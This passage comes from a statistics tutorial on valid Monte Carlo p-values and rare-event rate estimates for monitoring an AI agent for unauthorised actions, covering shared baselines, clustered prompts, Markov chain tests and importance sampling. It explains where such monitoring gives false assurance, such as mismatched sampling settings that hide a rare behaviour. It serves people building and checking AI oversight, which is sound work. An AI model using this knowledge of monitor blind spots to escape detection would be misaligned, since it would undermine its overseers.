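| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.30% |

With 999 draws, a 5% test has a true false-alarm rate close to 5% for almost any baseline. The spread of that rate across baselines, as a proportion of the level, is about 1/√(ma), where ma is the number of draws expected beyond the cut-off. That number is about 50 for the 5% test but only about one for a 0.1% test, so the rate at 0.1% varies as much relative to the level as it would with 19 draws at 5%. The last row shows the engineer's original result, no exceedance in 999 draws. Its p-value is 0.001, but the upper bound on the tail probability is 0.30%.

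Deng and Fu (2026) give an example of error from a single baseline in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*. They fixed one set of 500 draws from a normal distribution and tested 200,000 further draws from the same distribution against it. At the 5% level, 5.7% of the further draws raised false alarms. The excess came from the baseline, not the method, so testing more draws wouldn't have brought the rate down to 5%.

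An engineer can allow for such errors by using a stricter cut-off. Vovk gives the exact condition, which comes from the binomial distribution. To be 95% sure that the true rate of false alarms is at most 5% with a baseline of 999 draws, the engineer should raise an alarm only for p-values of 0.039 or less. With a baseline of 19 draws, no cut-off can give that assurance.

### The 59-draw rule

If none of m draws exceeds the threshold, the upper bound on the tail probability is below 5% only when 0.95^m is below 0.05. This takes at least 59 draws, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%.

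Nuclear engineers also use this number. To show that a quantity such as peak temperature would stay within its limit in an accident, they run a simulation with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result as an upper bound. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes this as a common approach in the industry. With 59 runs, the highest result is above the true 95th percentile with at least 95% confidence. The method is named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, and *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) notes that the Beta distribution behind it is the same whatever the distribution of the results. Vovk's condition also follows from this older theory.

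The rule requires more draws if there are exceedances. The engineer needs 93 draws if one scores as high as the observed output, and 124 if two do. The p-values are 0.017 for no exceedances in 59 draws, 0.021 for one in 93 and 0.024 for two in 124. So at these sample sizes, the engineer needs a p-value near 0.02 to be 95% sure that the tail probability is below 5%.

Hallee and Metzroth object that limits from 59 runs tend to be far above the 95th percentile, which can make a safety analysis too conservative. On average, only 1/60 of the distribution, or 1.7%, lies above the highest of 59 runs. The maximum also varies widely between samples. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) compares the highest value in one sample of 59 with those in 1,000 further samples of the same size, and 234 of the new maxima were higher. On average half would be higher, so the first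 sample gave a relatively cautious limit.

### One baseline for many outputs

A company might reuse a baseline by scoring 999 outputs once, then comparing every output in its log with them. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses a baseline this way to detect invented facts in a language model's answers. The baseline is a set of prompts that don't produce hallucinations, and the method tests new answers against it. The paper's limit on false alarms holds with a stated probability if the baseline is large enough.

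When a baseline is reused, the errors no longer cancel. If the highest of 19 draws happens to be low, every later output is more likely to exceed it. About one company in seven would have a baseline with an actual false-alarm rate above 10%, and would keep that rate until it sampled a new baseline.

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, show that p-values computed from the same baseline follow a *Pólya urn* model. The 19 baseline draws divide the range of scores into 20 gaps, and the urn starts with one ball for each gap. If the system is unchanged, placing each new output is like taking a ball at random to choose its gap, then returning that ball with another of the same kind. Each output therefore makes later outputs more likely to fall in the same gap. The first output has a 1/20 chance, or 5%, of beating all 19 draws. If it does,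 the second has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, and if both do, the third has a 3/22 chance, or 13.6%.

If the company checks 100 outputs from an unchanged system against the same 19 draws at the 5% level, it should expect five false alarms, just as it would with a new baseline for each output. But it has a 16% chance of getting none and a 16% chance of getting ten or more, compared with 0.6% and 2.8% with new baselines. An engineer who saw ten alarms and assumed that the tests were independent would mistake them for fairly strong evidence that the system had changed.

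### Combining p-values from one baseline

Many mildly unusual outputs can together be evidence of a change that no single output reveals. *Fisher's combination test*, which is different from Fisher's exact test, sums −2 log p over N p-values. If the p-values are independent and nothing has changed, the total follows a chi-square distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2N. The test flags a change when the total is unusually large.

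Bates and colleagues prove that this test fails when the p-values share a baseline. With m baseline draws, any two p-values have a correlation of 1/(m+2), which is only about 0.001 for 999 draws. But 3,000 outputs form about 4.5 million pairs, and their small correlations add up. For N outputs, the variance of the total is about 1 + N/m times what the test assumes.

| Outputs combined, with 999 baseline draws | False-alarm rate of a 5% Fisher test |
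|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 20.5% |

These rates are averages over baselines, calculated with Bates and colleagues' large-sample formula. With 3,000 outputs, one baseline in ten has a false-alarm rate above about 72%. As the number of outputs grows further, the average rate approaches 50%. With that much data, the test can detect the slight difference between any finite baseline and its source, and about half of baselines differ in the direction that raises an alarm.

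The correction multiplies the usual margin above the expected total of 2N by √(1 + N/m), where N is the number of outputs and m is the number of baseline draws. With three outputs for every baseline draw, the margin doubles, so the total for 3,000 outputs has to reach about 6,360 instead of 6,180.

Two-sample permutation tests avoid the problem because shuffling the labels among all 3,999 outputs accounts for chance variation in both the baseline and the log. Bates and colleagues mention this connection but don't explore it. A two-sample test is probably the more natural choice for a single question about a whole batch of outputs.

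### Flagging individual outputs

The engineer may instead want a list of suspicious outputs to read. The usual aim is then to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged outputs that are false alarms. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most ak/N. It then flags the outputs with the k smallest p-values.

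Dependence can break this procedure too, but Bates and colleagues prove that a shared baseline doesn't. An unlucky baseline makes all the p-values small together, but under this kind of positive dependence the false discovery rate is still at most a, averaged over baselines. The same limit holds for Storey's version, which gains power by estimating how many of the outputs are unremarkable, though positive dependence can make that version fail in other settings. Their proof assumes that the unremarkable outputs are mutually independent. *The Randomized BH Procedure* (2026) proves the basic guarantee under a weaker condition, that these outputs are exchangeable with the baseline whatever the other outputs are.

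This guarantee also holds only on average, so Bates and colleagues measured how much the false discovery rate varied between baselines on seven standard outlier-detection data sets, with a target rate of 20%. On mammography data, the rate averaged 19% but was 29% or more for the worst tenth of baselines. On credit card fraud data, it also averaged 19% and was 23% or more for the worst tenth.

Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, note that a limit on the average share of false alarms may not reassure someone much if they have only one data set. They calculate an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms among the flagged outputs. The bound holds at every cut-off at once with, for example, 90% confidence, so the engineer can choose the cut-off after seeing the results.

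If there are no ties, the p-values of N new outputs from an unchanged system, each ranked against the same m baseline outputs, have the same joint distribution whatever the model or grader. An engineer can therefore simulate them without calling the model, by drawing m + N random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treating the first m as the baseline, and ranking the rest against them. Repeating this many times shows how many small p-values an unchanged system would produce with a shared baseline of size m.

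A baseline of 999 draws is also too small to find a few bad outputs in a long log. No p-value can be below 0.001, so in a log of 1,000 outputs with a 5% false discovery rate target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags either at least 20 outputs or none. The engineer would need 19,999 draws to be able to flag just one.

Deng and Fu examine getting around this limit by replacing each p-value with a random number between b/(m+1) and (b+1)/(m+1). This is valid when each output gets its own independent random number, and it can produce discoveries where the ordinary procedure can't. But it doesn't make the baseline more informative. Randomising moves a p-value by at most 1/(m+1), while the error from the baseline draws is usually of order 1/√m. The method is also easy to misapply. In a simulation with 19 baseline draws, 1,000 tests and a 5% target, giving the smallest random numbers to the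 highest scores raised the false discovery rate from about 2.5% to more than 30%.

### Correcting for the baseline in hand

Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that makes p-values calibration-conditionally valid. The engineer chooses δ, the share of baselines for which the guarantee may fail, and replaces each possible p-value i/(m+1), where i is one more than the number of exceedances, with a larger number b_i. The correction sets b_1 to b_m so that, for at least a share 1 − δ of baselines, the true tail probability above the i-th highest draw is at most b_i for every i at once.

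Their simplest version uses a generalisation of an inequality due to Simes. For an output that beats every baseline draw, it gives

b_1 = 1 − δ^(2/m).

With δ = 0.1 and the engineer's 999 draws, the p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.0046, and with δ = 0.05 it becomes 0.0060. Larger p-values increase proportionally less. For example, with 1,000 draws and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

With 19 draws and δ = 0.1, the correction raises the smallest p-value this baseline can produce from 0.05 to about 0.21, so no output could be significant at the 5% level.

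For the output that exceeded all 999 draws, the corrected p-value of 0.0046 is about twice the ordinary 90% upper bound on its tail probability, 0.0023. The ordinary bound covers any number of outputs, but only those above the highest draw. The correction covers every rank, so the engineer can use any cut-off. It also makes Fisher's combination test and other methods that assume independence safe for at least 90% of baselines, because p-values for independent outputs are independent once the baseline is fixed.

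The correction lowers power. In the log of 1,000 outputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have to flag either no outputs or at least 92, compared with at least 20 without the correction. A related version of the correction reduced the share of outliers detected from 18% to 6% on the mammography data, but only from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud, where outliers were easier to find. Bates and colleagues let the user choose between the two kinds of p-value. The correction seems most worthwhile when a company will rely on one baseline for a long time and false alarms are expensive.

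### Whether a small baseline costs only power

Phipson and Smyth are less concerned about small baselines. When a referee asked them to warn readers against choosing m too small, they replied that with exact p-values "the only penalty" is a loss of power.

A single test at the 5% level with a new baseline has a 5% false-alarm rate, whether it uses 19 draws or 999. That rate already includes the risk of an unlucky baseline.

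Their claim doesn't cover interpreting p as the tail probability, which they reject. An engineer who reports that "only 5% of normal outputs score this high" is interpreting it that way. With 19 draws, the true figure could be 14%.

The claim also does not cover a reused baseline. Phipson and Smyth average over all the data sets that might have been observed, with new simulations for each, whereas a company that keeps its baseline has only one set of draws. The average then describes what happens across many such companies.

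Reusing one large baseline for many checks is better than sampling a small one for each, as long as any method for combining the results accounts for the shared baseline. Suppose the company plans to check 200 outputs. With 19 new draws for each, it needs 3,800 draws in total. If it pools about the same number into one shared baseline, a 5% test will have a true false-alarm rate within about 0.4 percentage points of 5% (one standard deviation), and p-values can go far below 0.05.

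### What to report

No exceedances in 19 draws, four in 99 and 49 in 999 all give p = 0.05, but the 95% upper bounds on the tail probability are 14.6%, 9.0% and 6.2%. A report should therefore add the upper bound to p, m and b, and say how many other outputs the engineer has tested against the same draws. For the original check with 999 draws, the engineer could write:

> "The logged output scored higher than all 999 baseline draws (m = 999, b = 0), so p = 0.001. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its tail probability is 0.30%. We have tested no other outputs against these draws."

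## Dependent, selected or mismatched baseline draws

The add-one rule gives a valid p-value because, when nothing has changed, the observed output is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 outputs. Independent draws from the right source meet this condition, even if there are only 19 of them. The condition can fail, even with a thousand draws, if the draws come from only a few prompts, repeat one another or come from the wrong source, or if somebody picked the observed output for its high score. When it fails, the add-one formula still gives a number, but that number is not a valid p-value.

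### Ten prompts with a hundred outputs each

Suppose the engineer's log contains an output to an untested prompt. That output scores higher than all 1,000 outputs in the engineer's baseline, which has 100 from each of ten similar prompts. The add-one rule gives 1/1,001.

But some prompts bring the agent closer to an unauthorised call than others. In the extreme case, the prompt alone determines the score, and the baseline contains only ten different scores. If the ten baseline prompts and the new one are all a random sample of the prompts users send, the new one has a 1 in 11 chance of the highest score, so 9% of checks on an unchanged system would give "p = 1/1,001".

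One output from each of the ten prompts, together with the logged output, makes 11 exchangeable outputs, so the logged one beats the other ten with probability at most 1/11. It must beat those ten to beat all 1,000 baseline outputs, so the probability of beating all 1,000 is also at most 1/11. The true probability lies between 1/1,001 and 1/11, depending on how strongly the prompt affects the score. An engineer who doesn't know how strong that effect is should report 1/11.

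If there are exceedances, the engineer can add up the shares of exceedances for the ten baseline prompts, add 1 for the new prompt, and divide by 11. The 1 is the new prompt's share in the worst case, where all its other outputs would score at least as high as the logged one. For example, if 30 of one baseline prompt's 100 outputs are exceedances and the other baseline prompts have none, the p-value is 1.3/11, or 0.12. Pooling all the outputs would give 31/1,001, or 0.031.

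Estimates of a rate have the same problem. If none of the 1,000 outputs is a hit, the average rate over those ten prompts is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the sample size for estimating the share of *all* prompts that provoke the behaviour is only ten, so the 95% upper bound on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. Here, a prompt counts as provoking the behaviour if its rate is high enough (5% or more) that 100 outputs would almost certainly include a hit. The testers would need 59 prompts with no hits to bring the upper bound on the share below 5%.

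The claim therefore determines whether the outputs count as 1,000 observations or ten. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the general point that whether researchers must allow for clusters depends on how they sampled their data, not on correlation alone. It also gives the ecologist Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent.

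### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the dependent draws at hand. To find it, testers divide the number of draws by the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by its variance under simple random sampling. For clusters of c outputs each, it is

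design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, every output counts in full. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single output.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers. With the same correlation, the engineer's 1,000 outputs from ten prompts would be equivalent to only 38 independent outputs. More outputs from those prompts could never raise this above 39, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by the intraclass correlation.

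Ignoring the design effect makes results look too precise. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. It then reported that they held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses and that its confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide, though its main findings held when analysed by prompt. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested models on maintenance questions generated from rules, with about 45 questions per rule and a correlation of about 0.9 within each rule. Allowing for this correlation widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. None of the four closest comparisons between leading models showed a significant difference when each rule counted as one observation.

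Repeated grading helps little for the same reason. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item in a test set ten times. The ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

If two versions of the agent answer the same prompts, differences between prompts largely cancel out, and *Who Gets Named* points out that the usual design effect would then correct in the wrong direction. Testers should compare these versions prompt by prompt instead. For other comparisons, they can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole prompts to see how much a result varies.

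With few prompts, even a method that accounts for clusters can be unreliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for one standard method, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate actually produce false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. The best remedy is to sample more prompts and fewer outputs from each. A thousand randomly chosen prompts with one output each would support both the 1/1,001 and the 0.3% bound for new prompts.

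### Sharing information between prompts

A *hierarchical model* treats each prompt's rate as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the individual rates and the spread of that distribution together. The estimate for a prompt with little data then also uses data from the other prompts, which avoids the problem with giving every prompt a separate prior.

*HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses such models for tests in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions are grouped by subject area, and several AI models attempt the same tasks. The institute says that solving a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, so samples are often small. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, some tasks were always solved and others never. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary by more than chance, fitted the results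 better than a model that didn't.

A hierarchical model can't learn how much prompts differ if it has no hits to learn from. Suppose the rates follow a beta distribution across prompts. After 0 hits in ten sets of 100 outputs, the 95% upper bound on the average rate over new prompts depends almost entirely on the assumed correlation:

| Assumed intraclass correlation of hits | Upper bound on the average rate |
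|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 0.85% |
| 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 26% |

The data are equally clean in every row, so testers who report 0.85% should say where the 0.05 came from, such as an earlier version of the agent that did produce hits. Without such an assumption, they can claim only 26%.

When an automated tool writes hundreds of variations on a few attacks, testers may not know which prompts belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this with a hierarchical model that groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings. It suggests that rigid groups may work poorly when the boundaries between them are unclear.

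### Recycled outputs

Suppose the engineer can generate only 20 baseline outputs, so a program picks from them at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. None of the picks scores as high as the observed output, so the add-one rule gives 1/10,001.

The picks contain only 20 different scores, so an observed output that beats all 20 beats every pick, however many the program makes. An unchanged system produces such an output once in 21 checks, so the correct p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A p-value of 1/10,001 would understate that rate by a factor of about 476.

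A permutation test can't give a smaller p-value either. With 21 outputs, there are only 21 ways to choose which one is labelled "observed", so the smallest possible p-value is again 1/21.

Recycling can happen by accident, for example when software stores a model's reply and returns it the next time someone sends the same prompt. A baseline with far fewer distinct outputs than draws suggests recycling, unless the task has only a few likely answers. In that case separate runs can legitimately produce the same output, so the engineer has to check the software instead. The remedy for recycling is to set m to the number of separate runs of the model.

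### Baselines from a fitted distribution

The engineer might instead fit a normal curve to the 20 scores and simulate 10,000 new scores from it. The simulated scores are all different, but their mean and standard deviation still come from 20 outputs.

Even if real scores follow a normal curve, the curve fitted to 20 outputs is slightly wrong. A score that the fitted curve puts at 1 in 1,000 will turn up about once in 280 outputs, averaged over possible sets of 20. If real scores have a longer tail than a normal curve, the error can be much larger, and 20 outputs contain little information about such a tail.

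A related problem arises when researchers fit and test a model on the same data. To compute a *posterior predictive p-value*, they fit a Bayesian model to the observed data, draw parameter values from the posterior, and simulate a new data set from each draw. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that disagree with the model at least as much as the real one does. Because the model was fitted to the real data, these p-values tend to be close to 0.5, and tests based on them usually reject the model too rarely.

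But posterior predictive p-values can also be too small. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, 2015) compares them with the p-value a researcher would compute if they knew the true parameters. That ideal p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the posterior predictive p-value is its average over the plausible parameter values. Averaging usually moves it towards a half. However, if half of the plausible values give 0.02 and the other half give 0.08, the average is 0.05. When all ideal p-values below 0.10 pair up like this, the researcher gets a p-value of 0.05 in 10% of data sets, whereas a uniform p-value would be that low in only 5%.

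Meng proved in 1994 that the false-alarm rate can't be more than twice the intended level, and Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson show that it can reach that limit. Doubling the p-value therefore keeps the false-alarm rate within the intended level if the model and prior are correct, but it makes a test that is usually too conservative even more so.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests* (Howes, 2023) describes two ways to avoid fitting the unknown parameters. If a summary of the data contains all the information about them, the researcher can simulate only data sets with the same value of that summary as the observed data. Otherwise, the researcher can compute a p-value for every possible parameter value and report the largest, as *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters* also does. This can take a lot of computation and reduce power. For the engineer, running the model more times is simpler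 than either method.

### Markov chains that have not mixed

Sometimes researchers can't draw directly from the distribution specified by the null hypothesis. For example, political scientists testing whether a voting map is biased would like to compare it with random maps that meet the same legal rules, but there are too many such maps to list and no simple way to pick one fairly. Instead, they can start from one map and make small random changes to it.

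This is a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Its *stationary distribution* is one that the steps preserve, so if the first state comes from it, every later state does too. A chain has *mixed* when it has run long enough for its starting point to stop mattering. (Markov chains can also sample rare outputs from a language model, as the next section explains.)

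Howes gives an example of a chain that mixes slowly. The states are whole numbers from 1 to 100, with half the probability clustered around 25 and half around 75. The chain moves at most one place at a time and hardly ever crosses the gap. If it starts at 25 and runs for 999 steps, it will almost certainly stay in the lower cluster. An observed value of 75 then exceeds all 999 draws and gets a p-value of 0.001, even though it is an ordinary value. Nearly half of all values from an unchanged source would get the same p-value.

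Starting the chain at the observed state doesn't solve this. Under the null hypothesis, every state then has the right distribution, but the states are not exchangeable because neighbouring states resemble each other. Suppose the chain is a walk that moves up or down one place with equal probability, on a circle so large that wrapping around can be ignored. The starting state is the highest if the first step goes down and the walk never climbs back. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) gives the probability of this as about 1/√(2πk) for a walk of k steps. With 999 steps, this is about 1 in 79, nearly 13 times the 1 in 1,000 that the add-one rule reports.

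### Besag and Clifford's exact methods

In *Generalized Monte-Carlo Significance Tests*, Besag and Clifford (1989) found two ways to get a valid p-value from a Markov chain, whether or not it has mixed. Both require running the chain backwards as well as forwards. If the chain is *reversible*, meaning that a stationary run is statistically the same in either direction, a backward step is simulated in the same way as a forward one.

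The parallel method works as follows:

1. Start at the observed state and run the chain backwards for L steps. Call the state it reaches the hub.
2. From the hub, run m separate chains forwards for L steps each, and keep only their final states.
3. Rank the observed state among these m states and use the add-one rule. Leave the hub out of the ranking.

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed state, like the other m states, is the end of an L-step run from the hub, so all m + 1 states are exchangeable.

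The serial method uses one long run:

1. Choose a position at random from 0 to m, and put the observed state there.
2. Run the chain backwards from the observed state to fill the earlier positions, and forwards to fill the later ones.
3. Rank the observed state among all m + 1 states and use the add-one rule.

Under the null hypothesis, the finished sequence looks like any other stationary run, so no one can tell from it where the simulation began. The randomly chosen starting position therefore has a 1/(m+1) chance of being the position of the highest state. Running the chain only forwards from the observed state fails because the observed state is then always at one end of the sequence, where an extreme value is more likely.

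Howes shows that both methods are special cases of a more general one. The researcher draws a tree, a network without loops, in which each link is one step of the chain. The researcher marks some points for comparison, while others, such as the hub of a star-shaped tree, only help to generate states. The researcher then places the observed state on a randomly chosen marked point and fills in the rest by running the chain along the links, forwards or backwards according to each link's direction. Because only one path joins any two points, the states have the same joint distribution wherever the process starts. The parallel method uses a star-shaped tree, and the serial method uses a straight line.

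With 999 comparison states, the serial method's states lie on average about 334L steps from the observed state, compared with 2L in the parallel method. But the parallel method can run all its forward chains at the same time on different machines, which allows a larger L.

A slow chain reduces power. In an example from Howes, each state has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before, and the observed value comes from a normal distribution shifted upwards by two standard deviations. A test using independent draws would detect the shift 64% of the time at the 5% level. The parallel method with L = 10 would detect it only 21% of the time, even with unlimited comparisons.

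Drawing the baseline from a chain also changes what a small p-value means. In Howes's example with two clusters, the exact methods are likely to reject an observed value of 40 because it is high for the lower cluster. A test with independent draws would almost never reject it, since about half of all values are higher. Both tests keep their false-alarm rates, but the chain-based methods measure how extreme a state is compared with its neighbours.

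Researchers can check whether a chain has mixed by starting it from several places and seeing whether the scores settle into the same range. Howes warns that they must not use the observed data for these checks or to choose L.

### A test that needs no mixing

Chikina and colleagues keep the simple procedure of running the chain forwards from the observed state, and correct the p-value instead. If the observed state is among the most extreme fraction ε of all the states in the run, counting itself, they report

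p = √(2ε).

The chain must be reversible, but it needn't mix or even be able to reach every state. After 999 steps with no exceedance, ε is 1/1,000 and the p-value is 0.045. A p-value of 0.001 would take about two million steps.

The proof is short when there are no exceedances. Let P be the chance that an ordinary starting state scores higher than the k states after it. At any position in a stationary run of k + 1 states, the states before and after are independent given the state there, and both sides behave like runs that start from it. That state therefore scores higher than all the others with probability at least P². Only one state in the run can be the highest, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all k + 1 positions. So (k + 1)P² is at most 1, and P is at most 1/√(k + 1). The random walk shows that no general rule can do much better.

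They applied the test to Pennsylvania's map of 18 congressional districts, with a chain that moved one precinct at a time for about a trillion steps. In one run, no other map had a score as extreme as the real one. Every p-value was below 0.0005, though some districts had barely moved from their original positions.

Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) report in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* that they hadn't known of Besag and Clifford's work when they published the original test. They prove that running the chain for a fixed number of steps in two independent directions gives p = 2ε, so 500 steps each way with no exceedance gives 0.002. The serial method gives about 0.001 for the same number of steps. The fixed-length version is easier to explain to a court, which mattered to them, but the serial method is the better choice for an engineer who only wants the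 strongest valid test.

### Picking the oddest output

The engineer's log held one output for the prompt. Suppose it had held 5,000, and a colleague had sent the engineer the highest-scoring one.

If the system is unchanged, the 5,000 live outputs and the 999 baseline draws are exchangeable, so the highest of the 5,999 is a live output with probability 5,000/5,999, or about 83%. The colleague's output would therefore score higher than every baseline draw in about 83% of checks, and the add-one rule would give 0.001 each time.

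If the highest of N live outputs exceeds all m baseline draws, the correct p-value is N/(N + m). Even mild selection matters, since the highest of ten outputs exceeds all of 999 baseline draws about 1% of the time by chance, and the highest of 100 does so 9% of the time. For the highest of 5,000 to be significant at the 5% level, it would have to exceed all of 95,000 baseline draws.

This correction requires N, which is often unknown because the output came from a user's complaint or a screenshot that spread online, and nobody counted the ordinary outputs that people ignored. The engineer should then treat the strange output as a reason to test and a guide to what to look for, but calculate the p-value from new live outputs that nobody has selected. If the strange output contains an unauthorised call, it still proves that the system can make one.

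Choosing the score after seeing the output is a similar mistake, and sometimes hard to avoid. Pennsylvania's map was already well known when Chikina and colleagues tested it. They used two simple scores, one of them an established measure of bias older than the map, so that readers wouldn't suspect them of trying many scores and keeping the best.

### Baselines sampled at the wrong settings

The live service and the testers both sampled with temperature and top-p at 1. If the engineer's own software uses different defaults, the baseline is drawn from a different distribution, and the test can raise an alarm even though nobody has changed the live system.

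Suppose the agent chooses between two tokens. The usual token has probability 0.96 and leads to a safe action. The other has probability 0.04 and leads to a higher score than any safe action. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, the rarer token's probability falls from 4% to 1.1%, so about 11 of the engineer's 999 baseline draws will contain it. The unchanged live system produces it in 4% of outputs, and each of these outputs gets a p-value of roughly 0.012 or less. P-values that small therefore occur more than three times as often as they should.

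Truncated sampling is worse. With top-p at 0.95, the usual token alone reaches the threshold, so the software drops the other token. Its probability becomes exactly zero, and no baseline draw can contain it. The live system still produces it in 4% of outputs, and every one of them gets the smallest possible p-value. Taking more baseline draws makes this false evidence look stronger. With 999 draws, that p-value is 0.001 and occurs 40 times as often as it should, rising to 400 times with 9,999 draws, when it is 0.0001.

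The same mistake can make a rate look far too low. Testers who sampled at a top-p of 0.95 would find no such outputs in a million attempts and get an upper bound of three in a million, even though one in every 25 outputs from a service running at a top-p of 1 would be of this kind.

Other differences are harder to notice. A service may add the date or details about the user to its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on how testers prompt, sample and score, as well as on the model.

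A small mismatch has a limited effect. The *total variation distance* between two sources is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. Chikina and colleagues use the fact that if this distance is at most d, an event with probability p under one source has probability at most p + d under the other. A distance of 0.01 could therefore raise a false-alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.011. But small differences add up over a long output. If the distance is 0.001 for each token, it could be as much as 0.39 for outputs of 500 tokens.

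When the engineer doesn't know which settings the live service was meant to use, they can collect a separate baseline for each plausible set of settings, compute a p-value against each baseline, and report the largest. That p-value is valid if the intended settings are among those tested.

The engineer can also test the whole procedure by running the original model through the live service's software and checking a few hundred of its outputs against the baseline. About 5% should have p-values of 0.05 or less. A much larger share means something other than an update is causing the alarms.

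### Conditions, signs and remedies

| What the test needs | Sign that it has failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline outputs from the same prompt, or enough different prompts | Scores or hits differ more between prompts than within them | Count prompts, not outputs; sample more prompts |
| A separate model run for each draw | Far fewer distinct outputs than draws | Set m to the number of separate runs |
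| Draws from the real source | Scores come from a curve fitted to a few outputs | Run the model again, or report the largest p-value over all parameter values |
| A Markov chain that gives exchangeable states | Runs from different starting points give different scores | Use the parallel or serial method, or p = √(2ε) for a reversible chain |
| An observed output that nobody picked for its score | The output came from a complaint, or from a search through a log | Use N/(N + m) if it beats every draw and N is known; otherwise test new outputs |
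| The same settings, system prompt and model version | Outputs known to come from the unchanged model raise too many alarms | Record every setting and draw a new baseline |

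## Reweighting samples to reach lower rates

Sampling outputs from a source other than the one being measured distorts a baseline unless testers correct for the difference. They can correct for it exactly if they can compute how likely each output was under both sources. This lets them deliberately sample from a source that produces the rare behaviour often.

Evaluators need reweighting when the behaviour's rate is well below 1/n, where n is the number of outputs they can afford to sample. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes 10 million direct samples. At one cent each, those samples cost $100,000 for a single prompt.

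*Importance sampling* draws outputs from another distribution, called the *proposal*, and weights each one to estimate the rate under the original distribution. The proposal might be the same model at a higher temperature, with a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, or with its internal activity altered.

### The estimate and its variance

Let P(y) be the probability of an output y under the original model, and Q(y) its probability under the proposal. Both are products of token probabilities, so anyone with access to those can compute them. The rate is the sum of P(y) over all hits, and multiplying and dividing by Q(y) doesn't change it:

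rate = Σ P(y) = Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), summed over all hits.

The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the output's *weight*. The second sum is the average result of drawing from the proposal and counting each hit as w(y) and every other output as zero. After n draws, the estimate is therefore

estimate = (sum of the weights of the hits) / n.

A hit that the proposal makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased for any n, as long as the proposal can produce every hit that the original model can.

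Its precision depends on how often the proposal produces hits and how much their weights vary. If g is the proposal's hit rate, and v is the variance of the weights among hits divided by the square of their mean, then

(relative standard error)² = [(1 + v)/g − 1] / n.

The best possible proposal produces only hits, in the same proportions as the original model. Then g is 1 and v is 0, every weight equals the true rate, and one draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can normally build this proposal, but the formula shows that a proposal needs to produce frequent hits that resemble the original model's.

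Suppose the company's agent makes an unauthorised call once in 100,000 outputs to the folder-tidying prompt, and the testers find a proposal that does so once in ten. If the different outputs containing such a call occur in the same proportions relative to each other under the proposal as under the original, each has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 1/10,000. A thousand draws should give about 100 hits, and the estimate is then 100 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative standard error is √(9/1,000), or 9.5%. Direct sampling would need about 11 million outputs to match that precision.

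Real proposals have uneven weights. If the weights' standard deviation is twice their mean, v is 4 and the relative standard error rises to 22%. The testers would then need 4,900 draws to bring it down to 10%, still far fewer than 10 million.

### A confident figure eleven times too low

Suppose the agent makes two kinds of unauthorised calls. It sends an unwanted email once in 100,000 outputs and deletes a file it shouldn't once in a million, never both in the same output, so the total rate is 11 in a million. Under the testers' proposal, the agent deletes files in one output in ten but never sends an email.

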